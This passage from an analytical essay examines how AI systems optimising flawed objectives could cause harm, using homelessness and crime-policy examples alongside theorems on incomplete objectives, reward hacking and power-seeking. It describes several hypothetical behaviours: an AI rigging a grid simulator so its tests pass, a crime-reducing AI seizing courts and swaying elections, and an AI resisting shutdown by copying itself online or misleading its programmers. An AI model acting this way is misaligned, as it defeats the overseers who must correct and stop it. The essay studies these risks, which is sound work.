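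Most of the cities didn't know what had happened to the people who took the tickets. Gee told Democracy Now! (2017) that San Francisco gave out thousands of tickets between 2010 and 2015 but could produce follow-up records for only three people. In the previous section's made-up city, everyone who accepted a ticket stayed homeless, which is too pessimistic as a description of the real programmes. But because the local count falls whether a ticket ends someone's homelessness or moves it elsewhere, officials can't tell the two apart without follow-up.

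Gee also roughly estimated that San Francisco would have had 18,000 homeless people on a given night, instead of 7,000 to 8,000, if it had not sent away about 10,500 over 12 years. That almost certainly overstates the effect, because it assumes that everyone who left would still have been homeless in the city in 2017. The city sent away an average of about 875 people a year. If each would otherwise have been homeless there for one more year, the nightly count would have been about 875 higher.

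Coercion was uncommon, Gee said, but the terms could be harsh. Key West, Florida, made travellers sign a declaration that they would not use its homeless services if they returned. Two people who returned told the Guardian they were sleeping outdoors. More recently, San Francisco's mayor ordered staff to offer people a ticket out of town before offering them shelter. Mission Local puts the cost at about $275 per person, not counting staff. The city says nobody has to accept. But a critic quoted in LAist's *How California's Homeless Relocation Programs Really Work* argues that people can't choose freely when the offer comes from police who can arrest them for refusing to move on.

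### A trial of permanent housing

Canada tested a plan that directly addressed homeless people's need for housing. Between 2009 and 2013, the At Home/Chez Soi trial enrolled more than 2,000 homeless people with mental illness in five cities and randomly assigned them to Housing First or the usual services. Housing First participants received a rent subsidy, help finding an ordinary flat, and support from a team at a level that depended on their needs. They did not have to accept treatment or be sober.

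In the trial's final national report, Paula Goering and colleagues (2014) found that 62% of Housing First participants were housed throughout the last six months of the study, compared with 31% of those who received the usual services. Over the same period, 16% of Housing First participants had no housing at all, compared with 46% of the usual-services group.

The effect on health was much smaller. Mental health symptoms and substance use improved by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because many people had joined the trial at an especially bad time. Goering and colleagues found somewhat larger gains in quality of life and everyday functioning with Housing First. But Vicky Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2015) found no significant difference in general health-related quality of life among participants with moderate needs in four of the cities.

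The trial was therefore a clear success if the goal was fewer people without homes, but Housing First did no better than the usual services at helping people recover from addiction. The trial also compared individuals and did not measure the effect on homelessness in each city as a whole. Where flats are scarce, a participant with a subsidy may take one that another homeless person would have found. Housing First also costs far more at the start than a bus ticket, so an official with a small budget and a count due in January would have a reason to buy tickets instead. For participants with high needs, it cost about 22,000 Canadian dollars a year each, though savings on shelters, hospitals and other services offset much of that.

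### Why measures fail under pressure

Two "laws" describe what happened to the crime figures. Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell stated in 1976, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will suffer "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

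Goodhart's law explains why recorded crime may stop tracking actual crime once commanders' careers depend on the recorded figures. Campbell's law adds that policing itself may get worse, such as when a commander spends an afternoon talking a victim out of a complaint. Both laws describe tendencies and do not predict how large the distortion will be. In England and Wales, inspectors put pressure on police forces for a decade by measuring how well they recorded crime, and recording improved.

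The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a target can do harm even if nobody cheats. In their model, an agent divides effort between several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them better than others. Suppose a police commander will willingly work eight hours a day for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her chief asks for four hours on preventing burglaries, which affects the crime figures, and four on supporting victims, which does not. If he then adds a bonus for each burglary prevented, she may work ten hours, but she will spend all ten on burglaries and none on victims, because an hour with victims is just as tiring and earns her nothing extra.

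Whether he is worse off depends on how much he values the neglected task. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work, a flat salary beats any bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate. More generally, when only one of two tasks can be measured:

best bonus rate = (*b*₁ − *s* × *b*₂) ÷ (1 + *r*)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values to the principal of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *s* is the number of hours lost from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. The term *r* is larger if luck affects the measure more or the agent dislikes risk more. If each extra hour on burglaries takes half an hour from victim support, and an hour of victim support is worth twice as much as an hour on burglaries, the best bonus is zero. If victim support is worth more than that, the chief should penalise success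 against burglary.

The model can treat misreporting as another activity that raises the measured result but has no value to the principal, or does harm. The principal can weaken the reward, and can also measure the neglected task, as auditors in England and Wales did when they measured the accuracy of recording.

### How far this carries over to AI

An AI system told to reduce crime would work with the same imperfect measures. The law, their consciences, their colleagues and their own capacity also limit what human officials do, and these limits would apply differently to an AI system.

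An officer who falsifies a report risks dismissal or prosecution. A court might hold the developer or the city liable for what an AI system did, but the system itself cannot lose a pension or go to prison. It also has no career to protect, so it would not share the commanders' fear of humiliation at a Compstat meeting. That is an advantage only if nothing replaces the fear. Rewarding the system in training for lower recorded crime would give it an incentive similar to the commander's bonus.

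Conscience did not reliably prevent the manipulation of crime figures in New York, where one retiree recalled that "otherwise ethical men were driven to cook the books". Developers train current AI systems to refuse some harmful requests, which may provide some of the protection that conscience does in people. But reclassifying a robbery can look like ordinary paperwork, especially to a system that never meets the victim.

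The most important difference between a police department and an AI system may be that manipulating crime reports in a department takes many people, and any of them can talk. Adrian Schoolcraft, an NYPD officer, secretly taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come to the station, and an internal investigation later confirmed his allegations. If one AI system handled every report, no officer would be there to tape it. Adding more copies of the same system might not help much, because they would be likely to make the same choices. But a city could log everything the system did and let outsiders read the logs, which is far more scrutiny than the NYPD allowed.

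An AI system could also have much more capacity than any commander. A commander can visit only a few crime scenes to discourage complaints, but a system that answered every call could discourage every complaint. It could instead apply every recording rule correctly, which many English officers failed to do because they didn't know the rules. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the commander neglects victims because her effort is limited. A system with effort to spare would not have to choose between the two tasks, but it would still need a reason to help victims. A flat salary works for the commander only because she is willing to do the whole job without a bonus, and a developer could not assume the same of an AI system.

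## Why a search for the best plan can pick a harmful one

Most plans open to an AI system would make no difference to a city's homeless people. If the housing department's system sent emails made of random letters and ordered goods at random, the department would waste some money and 1,000 people would still sleep on the street. Arresting them all would take organisation, because somebody would have to find out where they sleep, write orders that police officers will obey and make room in the jails. The argument for danger therefore depends on its third and fourth premises, that a capable system ranks plans by the goal alone and that some of the top-ranked plans do great harm, as well as on the fact that a broad goal fits many plans, some of them harmful.

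### Random plans and optimised plans

A plan drawn at random from everything that could be written down would almost certainly be gibberish, and therefore harmless. But suppose we know only that the random plan would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as inventing a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Succeeding at something so hard usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things, and the plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats.

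Nobody has sampled such plans, so "very probably" is a judgement. The thought experiment is also a poor guide to easier goals. The Canadian trial of Housing First suggests that at least some effective plans for reducing homelessness are harmless. For a goal like that, the risk of harm depends on which effective plan a search would choose.

Whether a search picks a harmful plan can depend on how many plans it compares. Suppose that one plan in a million would lower the count of rough sleepers by doing something terrible, and that these plans score higher than any harmless one. A system that compares 100 random plans has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a terrible plan. A system that compares ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. The more capable system is more likely to do harm, even though both use the same scoring rule, because it is better at finding high-scoring plans.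 If the terrible plans scored lower than the best harmless ones, a longer search would make the city safer instead.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post written partly as a conversation, places the danger in the search for a plan rather than in the system that carries the plan out. One speaker points out that the same problem arises with an "oracle", a system that only outputs plans that would work. If such a plan had thousands of steps and the harm came from how they combined, a mayor might approve it without noticing the harm.

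### Perverse instantiation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called one form of this problem "perverse instantiation". Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains the term as an AI finding a way to satisfy its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Bostrom's example is a system with the goal of making people smile. It could tell jokes, but an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that good jokes might be a laborious way to produce smiles. Paralysing people's facial muscles in a permanent grin would be much more efficient.

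Bostrom argues that the programmers would not solve the problem by forbidding direct interference with facial muscles, because other perverse ways to reach the goal would remain. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to his book, mentions altering people's brain chemistry as one of them. Each ban removes some plans, and the search then picks the best plan that remains.

How much a ban helps depends on which plan ranks next. In the made-up city of the first section, arrests would leave the fewest people on the street, followed by payments to leave town, shelters and new housing. If the mayor forbids arrests and payments, a system that minimises the count will open shelters, which most mayors would accept. Two bans are enough because the list has only four plans. With millions of plans, she might have to forbid thousands of harmful ones before the search reached one she liked, and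 she would have to recognise each as harmful.

She also cannot solve the problem by forbidding every plan she did not expect, because an unexpected plan for reducing homelessness might be better than anything the housing department has thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that people explicitly want AI systems to make discoveries that nobody could specify in advance. The smile example shows only that a terrible solution can satisfy a goal. It does not show how common such goals are, or whether their worst solutions usually score highest.

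### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, used a mathematical model to work out when pursuing an incomplete objective makes people worse off. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, such as safety, liberty and clean air, and a person always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all increase without limit. The person gives a system an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise its score on that objective, which either reaches a maximum or rises without limit.

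If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the objective includes only safety, and some liberty remains. The system could still raise its score by trading a little more liberty for a little more safety, so this state cannot be final.

A made-up city shows how this affects the residents. They value safety, *s*, and liberty, *l*, which add up to 100 because each extra unit of safety costs a unit of liberty:

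value = √*s* + √*l*

The square roots mean that each extra unit of safety or liberty matters less to people who already have plenty of it.

| Safety | Liberty | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84 | 13.2 |
| 36 | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 84 | 16 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The city starts with safety at 16, and the mayor scores the system on safety alone. Until safety reaches 50, anyone checking the system's work would see residents' lives improve along with its score. After that, each gain in safety is worth less to residents than the liberty they lose for it, though they remain better off than at the start until safety passes 84. The system continues to 100. The last unit of liberty is worth 1 point of value to residents, and the safety they get for it is worth only 0.05, but the system's score still rises from 99 to 100.

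The model still holds if some safety measures don't restrict liberty. Better street lighting, for example, may make a city safer without reducing anyone's freedom. But such measures eventually run out, and a system that maximises safety will then turn to ones that reduce something else.

The residents in this example lose a lot, but their loss is limited because liberty cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. One is that, for any level of value, the possible worlds at or above that level form a "compact" set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the made-up city satisfy this condition, provided that each attribute contributes separately to value and that producing more of it never becomes almost free.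 The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Then, for any level of value, however low, optimisation will eventually bring value down to that level or below if the floor on that attribute is low enough. This holds whatever method the system uses to raise its score.

The floor matters a great deal. Suppose the made-up city has a constitution that guarantees residents 25 units of liberty, and the system cannot change it. The system would stop at 75 units of safety, leaving a value of 13.7, which is above the starting point. Any floor higher than 16 would leave residents better off than before, even though the objective still ignored liberty. Rights that courts enforce can act as floors for the attributes they protect. Other attributes lack this protection, and some, such as public debt, can get worse for a very long time.

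Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content for its users. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Overall value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Value peaks at 20, when each attribute is 5. But well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement. The score is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a value of about 14.1. The site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, so as the system raises its score, value rises briefly and then drops below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

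These losses come from giving the system one objective and never changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can gain if they revise the objective often enough and always include the attributes that matter most to them at the time. In the made-up city, when safety is 16, an extra unit of safety is worth more than twice as much as an extra unit of liberty. The mayor should therefore ask for safety, and stop the system when safety reaches 50, where an extra unit of each is worth the same. The proof assumes that the system reduces liberty only where this increases safety, and that it works slowly enough for her to react. Without the first assumption, the system could destroy a huge amount of liberty for a tiny gain in safety between two of her checks, and she could be sure of preventing this only by switching it off immediately.

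### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective that rewards what people want can still go wrong if it also rewards a step towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple case, that even a slight error of this kind can cause severe misalignment. In its example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, after which the system must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment spent at an intermediate stage, the system scores highest by staying at that stage forever.

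The same mistake could keep people in shelters. Suppose a system earns 100 points when it moves someone into a permanent home, and then has to wait 1,000 nights before it can help anyone else. The mayor knows that a shelter is often a step towards a home, so she adds 5 points for each night a person spends in a shelter. Over 1,000 nights, keeping someone in a shelter earns 5,000 points, while moving them into a home earns 100. A maximiser will keep the person in the shelter, even though the mayor gave 20 times as many points for a move into a home as for a night in a shelter.

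Anyone who saw these numbers could correct them. Designers have fixed many faulty objectives in this way, and most of the known failures have done little damage. A serious objection to the fourth premise, then, is that each harmful plan may just be the result of a mistake in the objective, which people can find and fix before it does serious damage.

### How much information a safe objective needs

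Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that a designer can usually fix a particular fault once someone has found it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list and rule out in advance. Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to keep a very capable system safe.

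An outcome in the model is a complete history of what happens. Each outcome has a true reward, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the designer wants it. She cannot write down all her preferences, so the system uses a proxy reward that approximates them. She might write the proxy in code, or the system might learn it from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The system also has the probability of each outcome under each plan, and it chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

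One practical example is an AI system that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the system raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout increases.

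Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines, which they explain with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by an untrained program will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. One baseline, the "contemporary value", is the best average true reward achievable by a plan that reflects no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. It roughly corresponds to leaving things as they are.

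Now suppose the robot is superintelligent and maximises a randomly generated objective. It would do everything in its power to reach the states that objective favoured, which might look nothing like the present world. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward that such a system can achieve with an objective containing no information about the world or the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be close to zero, and far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic.

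This definition covers a wide range of harm, because the threshold can be as high as the contemporary value. At that level, any result worse than leaving things alone, on average, would count as a catastrophe. The theorem is most worrying if the two baselines are far apart, as Marklund and colleagues assume.

The last concept is the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability that any plan could give it, averaged over the different ways the world might work. An exact ten-year history of a city, down to the wording of each email, has an extremely low attainability even for a very capable system.

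The theorem states that if the system's average true reward is at or above the safety threshold, then

bits in the objective ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × [*T* × log₂(*T* ÷ *B*) + (1 − *T*) × log₂((1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *B*))]

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and *T* is the safety threshold. The baseline term *B* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The bits on the left measure how much information the proxy reward gives about the true reward. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

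Suppose *T* is 0.5, *B* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then about 2.3, so a safe objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. If *B* is 2 to the power of minus 1,000, the expression is about 499, and the minimum is roughly 500 million bits. These inputs are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result as a problem of contingency planning. The designer has to choose the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. If she identifies only one safe outcome, it will probably turn out to be unattainable. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, she would need to identify about a million safe ones before she could expect one of them to be attainable.

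A simplified version of their proof shows where the 2.3 bits come from. It divides all outcomes into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The system will bring about whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. If the objective contains no information about the designer's wishes, that outcome has only a 1% chance of being safe. Raising the chance to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group on average, and the designer has to provide them for every group because she does not know which one will be attainable.

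### Comparing the bound with training data

A computer normally uses eight bits to store a character of English text. At six characters a word, including the space, 2.3 million bits is about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, and 500 million bits is about 200 such novels. Marklund and colleagues do not compare their bound with the text that developers use to train language models, but that text is far larger. A trillion words, which is fewer than the largest models train on, is roughly 48 trillion bits, nearly 100,000 times 500 million. English is repetitive, and compression might reduce the text to one bit per character, but it would still be about 12,000 times 500 million bits.

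People could therefore supply either amount. With these inputs, the theorem does not show that a safe objective is unattainable.

The comparison does not show that language models have safe objectives either. The theorem gives a minimum amount of information, and a safe objective might need much more. Only information about what people want counts toward that minimum, and much of the training text is about chemistry, football scores and the plots of films. Most importantly, the information has to affect what the system pursues, and a system can know what people want without pursuing it.

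The inputs might also be much larger. For the energy grid's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. At one terabyte each, a million outcomes would take about 170,000 times as many bits as the trillion words.

This estimate of terabytes holds only if safe outcomes are extremely rare among all conceivable ones. The theorem requires only enough information to pick out a safe outcome, not a full description of each one. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, fewer than seven bits would be enough, even if a full description took terabytes. Safe outcomes could be rare enough to require terabytes, because most conceivable arrangements of the world are disordered, just as most strings of letters are not sentences. But no system could bring about most of those arrangements.

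### What the theorem assumes

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper yet. Several of its assumptions could make a safe objective look harder to specify than it is.

The theorem treats the true reward of each outcome as independent of the rest, so learning that people value one outcome provides no information about any other. Real preferences are far more regular. Two histories of a city that differ only in the day a streetlamp fails are almost equally good. If a person objects to jailing 800 rough sleepers, we can infer that they will also object to jailing 801.

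Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into categories whose members all have the same true reward. The system knows the categories, so it can learn the true reward of a whole category from one example. The minimum has the same form as before, but now depends on how attainable the most attainable category is. They argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together, a whole category is no easier to attain than one of its members.

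That step is open to doubt. Suppose a category contains 1,000 outcomes, and each has an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The chance that the system can bring about at least one is then about one in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. The categories that matter to a mayor may be broader still. "Everyone who slept rough has a home, and nobody had to leave town" covers a vast number of histories, and they seem unlikely to all be impossible. If any one category had an even chance of being attainable, the minimum would be less than five bits. A safe objective might still need far more, but the theorem would no longer prove that it does. Even under the second theorem, the system cannot learn anything about one category from another.

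Both theorems also assume that an outcome's true reward is unrelated to whether it is attainable. The two are probably linked, because every attainable future starts from the present world, with its houses, hospitals and eight billion people. Attainable futures are therefore not a random sample of all conceivable ones, though many of them could still be terrible.

The designer's task is even harder because she is assumed to fix the objective in advance. In the simplified proof, she has to prepare for a million groups of outcomes because she does not know which one will be possible. Once the system has found out which one is, she needs to identify a safe outcome in only that group, which takes about seven bits of information if one in a hundred is safe. Marklund and colleagues agree that people could do better by updating the objective as the system works, through comments on its behaviour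 and answers to its questions about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. At a minimum, the designer would have to understand what the system was proposing, and the system would have to accept her correction.

The theorems also apply only to objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with "deontological" objectives, which judge the system's actions directly, for example by how closely they match what people would do. A rule against arresting anyone for sleeping outside would also be deontological. But they think the great promise of superintelligence depends on scoring outcomes, because a designer can then reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. A mayor who wanted a better housing plan than her officials could devise would be tempted to score outcomes for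 the same reason.

Finally, the system in both papers is an ideal optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system eventually reaches the best possible score or pushes it up without limit. Marklund and colleagues' system knows how the world works and finds the best plan. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system under tighter limits can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor objective. In practice, developers often stop training early and then leave the system unchanged, so it may not be maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of such systems to future work.

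Both papers assume the third premise, that the system ranks plans by its objective alone, without independently supporting it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, offer some experimental evidence for it. They turned a set of simple safety tests, known as gridworlds, into text tasks for language models. Each task had a reward that the model could observe and a hidden measure of whether it had behaved safely. Without further training, models consistently earned high observed rewards while doing worse on the hidden measure. Training them directly to earn more reward widened the gap.

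The results fit the premise, but gridworlds are tiny compared with a city. The gap also widened for a different reason from the one in the theorems. An ideal optimiser does harm because it searches every plan and finds the one that best exploits its objective. These models went wrong partly because they were competent enough at the start to find strategies that earned a good reward, and training locked them into these before they discovered safer ones.

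## Why an open-ended goal gives no reason to stop

A mayor can avoid much of the harm described in the previous section by stopping the system in time. If its goal is open-ended, like "reduce crime", the system has no reason to stop on its own. More money, time and control over residents would nearly always help it prevent more crime, and even after a year with no offences, it would still have the next year's offences to prevent.

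### Adding a target and a date

The mayor could ask instead for fewer than 500 homeless people in the city on 1 January 2030, but this target could have the same problem as filling the cauldron. Soares argues that a broom that maximises its expected score would keep working even though a full cauldron already earns the highest possible score, because it can't be certain the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

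The homelessness target has the same flaw. In this made-up case, the system scores 1 if the count on the date is below 500, and 0 otherwise. Its current plan has a 5% chance of failing, and each extra unit of resources, such as another leased hotel, halves that chance. After *n* extra units:

expected score = 1 − 0.05 × (½)ⁿ

Every unit raises the score, so a maximiser continues as long as it can get more. After 20 units, the chance of failure is about one in 21 million, and the system would still lease another hotel to halve it.

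The system does stop if resources count against its score. Suppose each unit costs 0.001, or a thousandth of the value of success.

| Extra units | Chance of failure | Gain from the latest unit | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.0125 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.0063 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 0.0031 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.0016 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

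The sixth unit would cost more than it gains, so the system stops after five.

The mayor doesn't have to get the cost exactly right. If she sets it ten times too low, the system buys eight units instead of five, because each unit does half as much as the one before. The same error matters more when the goal is "reduce crime." Suppose a city has 10,000 offences, each unit of resources prevents 1% of those that remain, and the system treats a unit as costing the same as one offence. It stops after 459 units, with about 99 offences left. If the cost is set ten times too low, it buys another 229 units.

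A penalty also restrains only what it covers. If the objective penalizes the use of hotels but not threats, the system has no reason to limit the threats. This is the same problem of neglected values, but in the penalty instead of the goal.

The date helps because once officials have published the January count, the system can do almost nothing to change it, so most of its reasons for gathering resources disappear. But Soares warns that a system with a limited goal may have parts whose goals are unlimited. One part might, for example, maximise how efficiently the system uses memory. In the city, a part that searches for empty beds could go on booking them long after the city was sure to meet its target.

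### Goals that help with almost any other goal

A system that never finishes its work will keep finding uses for money, information and time. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) makes this argument about a much less ambitious goal, claiming that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so its goal of playing well gives it a reason to prevent that. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. It could also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that some audience members objected angrily.

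Survival and money are instrumental goals for the robot, because it pursues them only for the sake of chess. In 2012 Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This claim is now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Besides survival and resources, the usual candidates include gaining information, thinking better, keeping options open and protecting one's final goals from change. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many if not all of these are ways of gaining or keeping power.

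Stuart Russell says that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also describes a robot that takes the safer of two routes to the supermarket because it is more likely to come back with milk if it survives, not because it fears death.

A single errand gives a robot little reason to seize power. As Ngo and colleagues note, survival helps a coffee-fetching system only until it has fetched the coffee. They argue that a system with a broad goal would have instrumental goals on much larger scales and over much longer periods. Suppose a system prevents 1,000 offences a year and could run for 20 years. If the mayor switches it off after one year, it will prevent 19,000 fewer offences. If its goal were only to help with policing one football match, switching it off the next morning would have almost no effect on that goal.

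### What this would mean for crime

No city has handed its crime policy to an AI system that works this way, so this example is hypothetical. A system with the goal of reducing crime would benefit from information about where people are and what they plan to do. Each new camera would help a little, as would access to phone records and private messages.

Information is of limited use to the system if other people decide what to do with it. Police commanders can ignore its advice, and judges can release people it expects to reoffend. Any of these decisions could make its plan fail, so controlling the police and the courts would raise its expected score. Taking that control might itself be a crime, but the system would count it as one offence against the thousands it could prevent. It might also persuade the legislature to make the takeover legal.

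Elections pose a similar problem. A candidate for mayor might want the system to care more about privacy. If the system predicts that this change would lead to more crime, its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by helping her opponent.

Soares argues that if the system predicts that the mayor will switch it off, it has an incentive to stop her, for example by copying itself onto the internet or convincing its programmers that it is safe. Designers could rewrite the objective so that pressing a button changes the system's goal from reducing crime to suspending itself. The system would then try to get someone to press the button if suspending itself were easier than reducing crime, and try to prevent that if it were harder. Designers could instead balance the scores for the two goals so that the button makes no difference to the total. The system would no longer tamper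 with the button, but it would accept a software update that deleted the button's code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that avoided both problems.

### A theorem about keeping options open

So far these are arguments from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result about agents that act optimally. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and the agent's actions move the world from one state to another. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible assignments of rewards to states:

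power of state *s* = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (*V* − *R*)

Here *V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R* is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its value a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit when the agent cares about the distant future.

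In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The left room has one state where it can stay for good, and the right room has two. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is ½, the average of one such number. From a state in the right room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two random numbers averages ⅔, so the agent has more power there than if it shuts down.

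The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. It applies if the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after the other, with the states relabelled. If we start with any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards in every possible way, the action that keeps more options open will be optimal in at least as many of the shuffles as the other. Going to the right room therefore tends to be better than going to the left room, and both tend to be better than shutting down.

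*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, calculated how strong this tendency is in the same example. If the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles, because the agent can stay for good in four states and only one of them is shutdown. In a larger world, the fraction could be much closer to one. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

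None of this proves that a trained AI system will seek power. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when that might happen on a large scale, and say their result for optimal agents still has to be extended to trained ones. Ngo and colleagues report that later work has extended such results to some non-optimal agents. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that an optimal agent that cares about the distant future will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

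### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this line of argument in two papers, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but argues that this doesn't show they will seek it. An argument for catastrophe would also have to show that they will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

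On his reading, the theorem supports a different conclusion from the one people draw. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A system could seek power in this sense to save whales, or could shut itself down if it valued shutdown most. Resistance to shutdown matters when a system is already trying to take over, because people might otherwise turn it off, but it doesn't explain why the system would try to take over.

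Thorstad also doubts that we can learn about an agent's motives by counting states. He adds a place called Dreamland to Turner and colleagues' example. Agents can enter Dreamland but never leave, and inside they can move freely among a huge number of states where they do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real systems would behave that way, people could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. In that case, the argument that agents will tend to avoid shutdown can't rest on shutdown being only one state among many.

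His other main objection is that the shuffling does not reflect how agents get their values. Suppose Thorstad meets an old woman crossing the road and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle those values would make a crime his best choice. That fraction is irrelevant to how likely he is to commit one, because neither his values nor his upbringing was random. Designers don't choose an AI system's training at random either. Anyone who argues that they will fail has to explain why their efforts would go so badly wrong.

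Thorstad's 2024 paper raises similar objections to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe, one of which humans live in. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever that helps it elsewhere. If it does care, it will still do so when it can gain enough in other regions. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This reply works against the model, but in a city the equivalent of the human region is everything residents value, and an instruction to reduce crime gives weight to only one part of that.

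### How far the replies succeed

The objection to shuffling is persuasive when we are predicting the behaviour of a system whose goal nobody knows, but it has less force when people know the goal. If a system pursues only less crime, we can check directly whether cameras, obedient courts and another year of operation would help, and they would. The system would have no reason to choose Dreamland, because counting sheep does not prevent crime. For the same reason, telling the system about Dreamland would not make it harmless.

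The bank robbery example is harder to answer. Thorstad leaves banks alone because he has other values. A system that gave enough weight to liberty and lawful government would also leave the courts alone, even if interfering with them would help reduce crime. The system's known goal is enough to predict what it would do only if none of its other values outweigh that goal.

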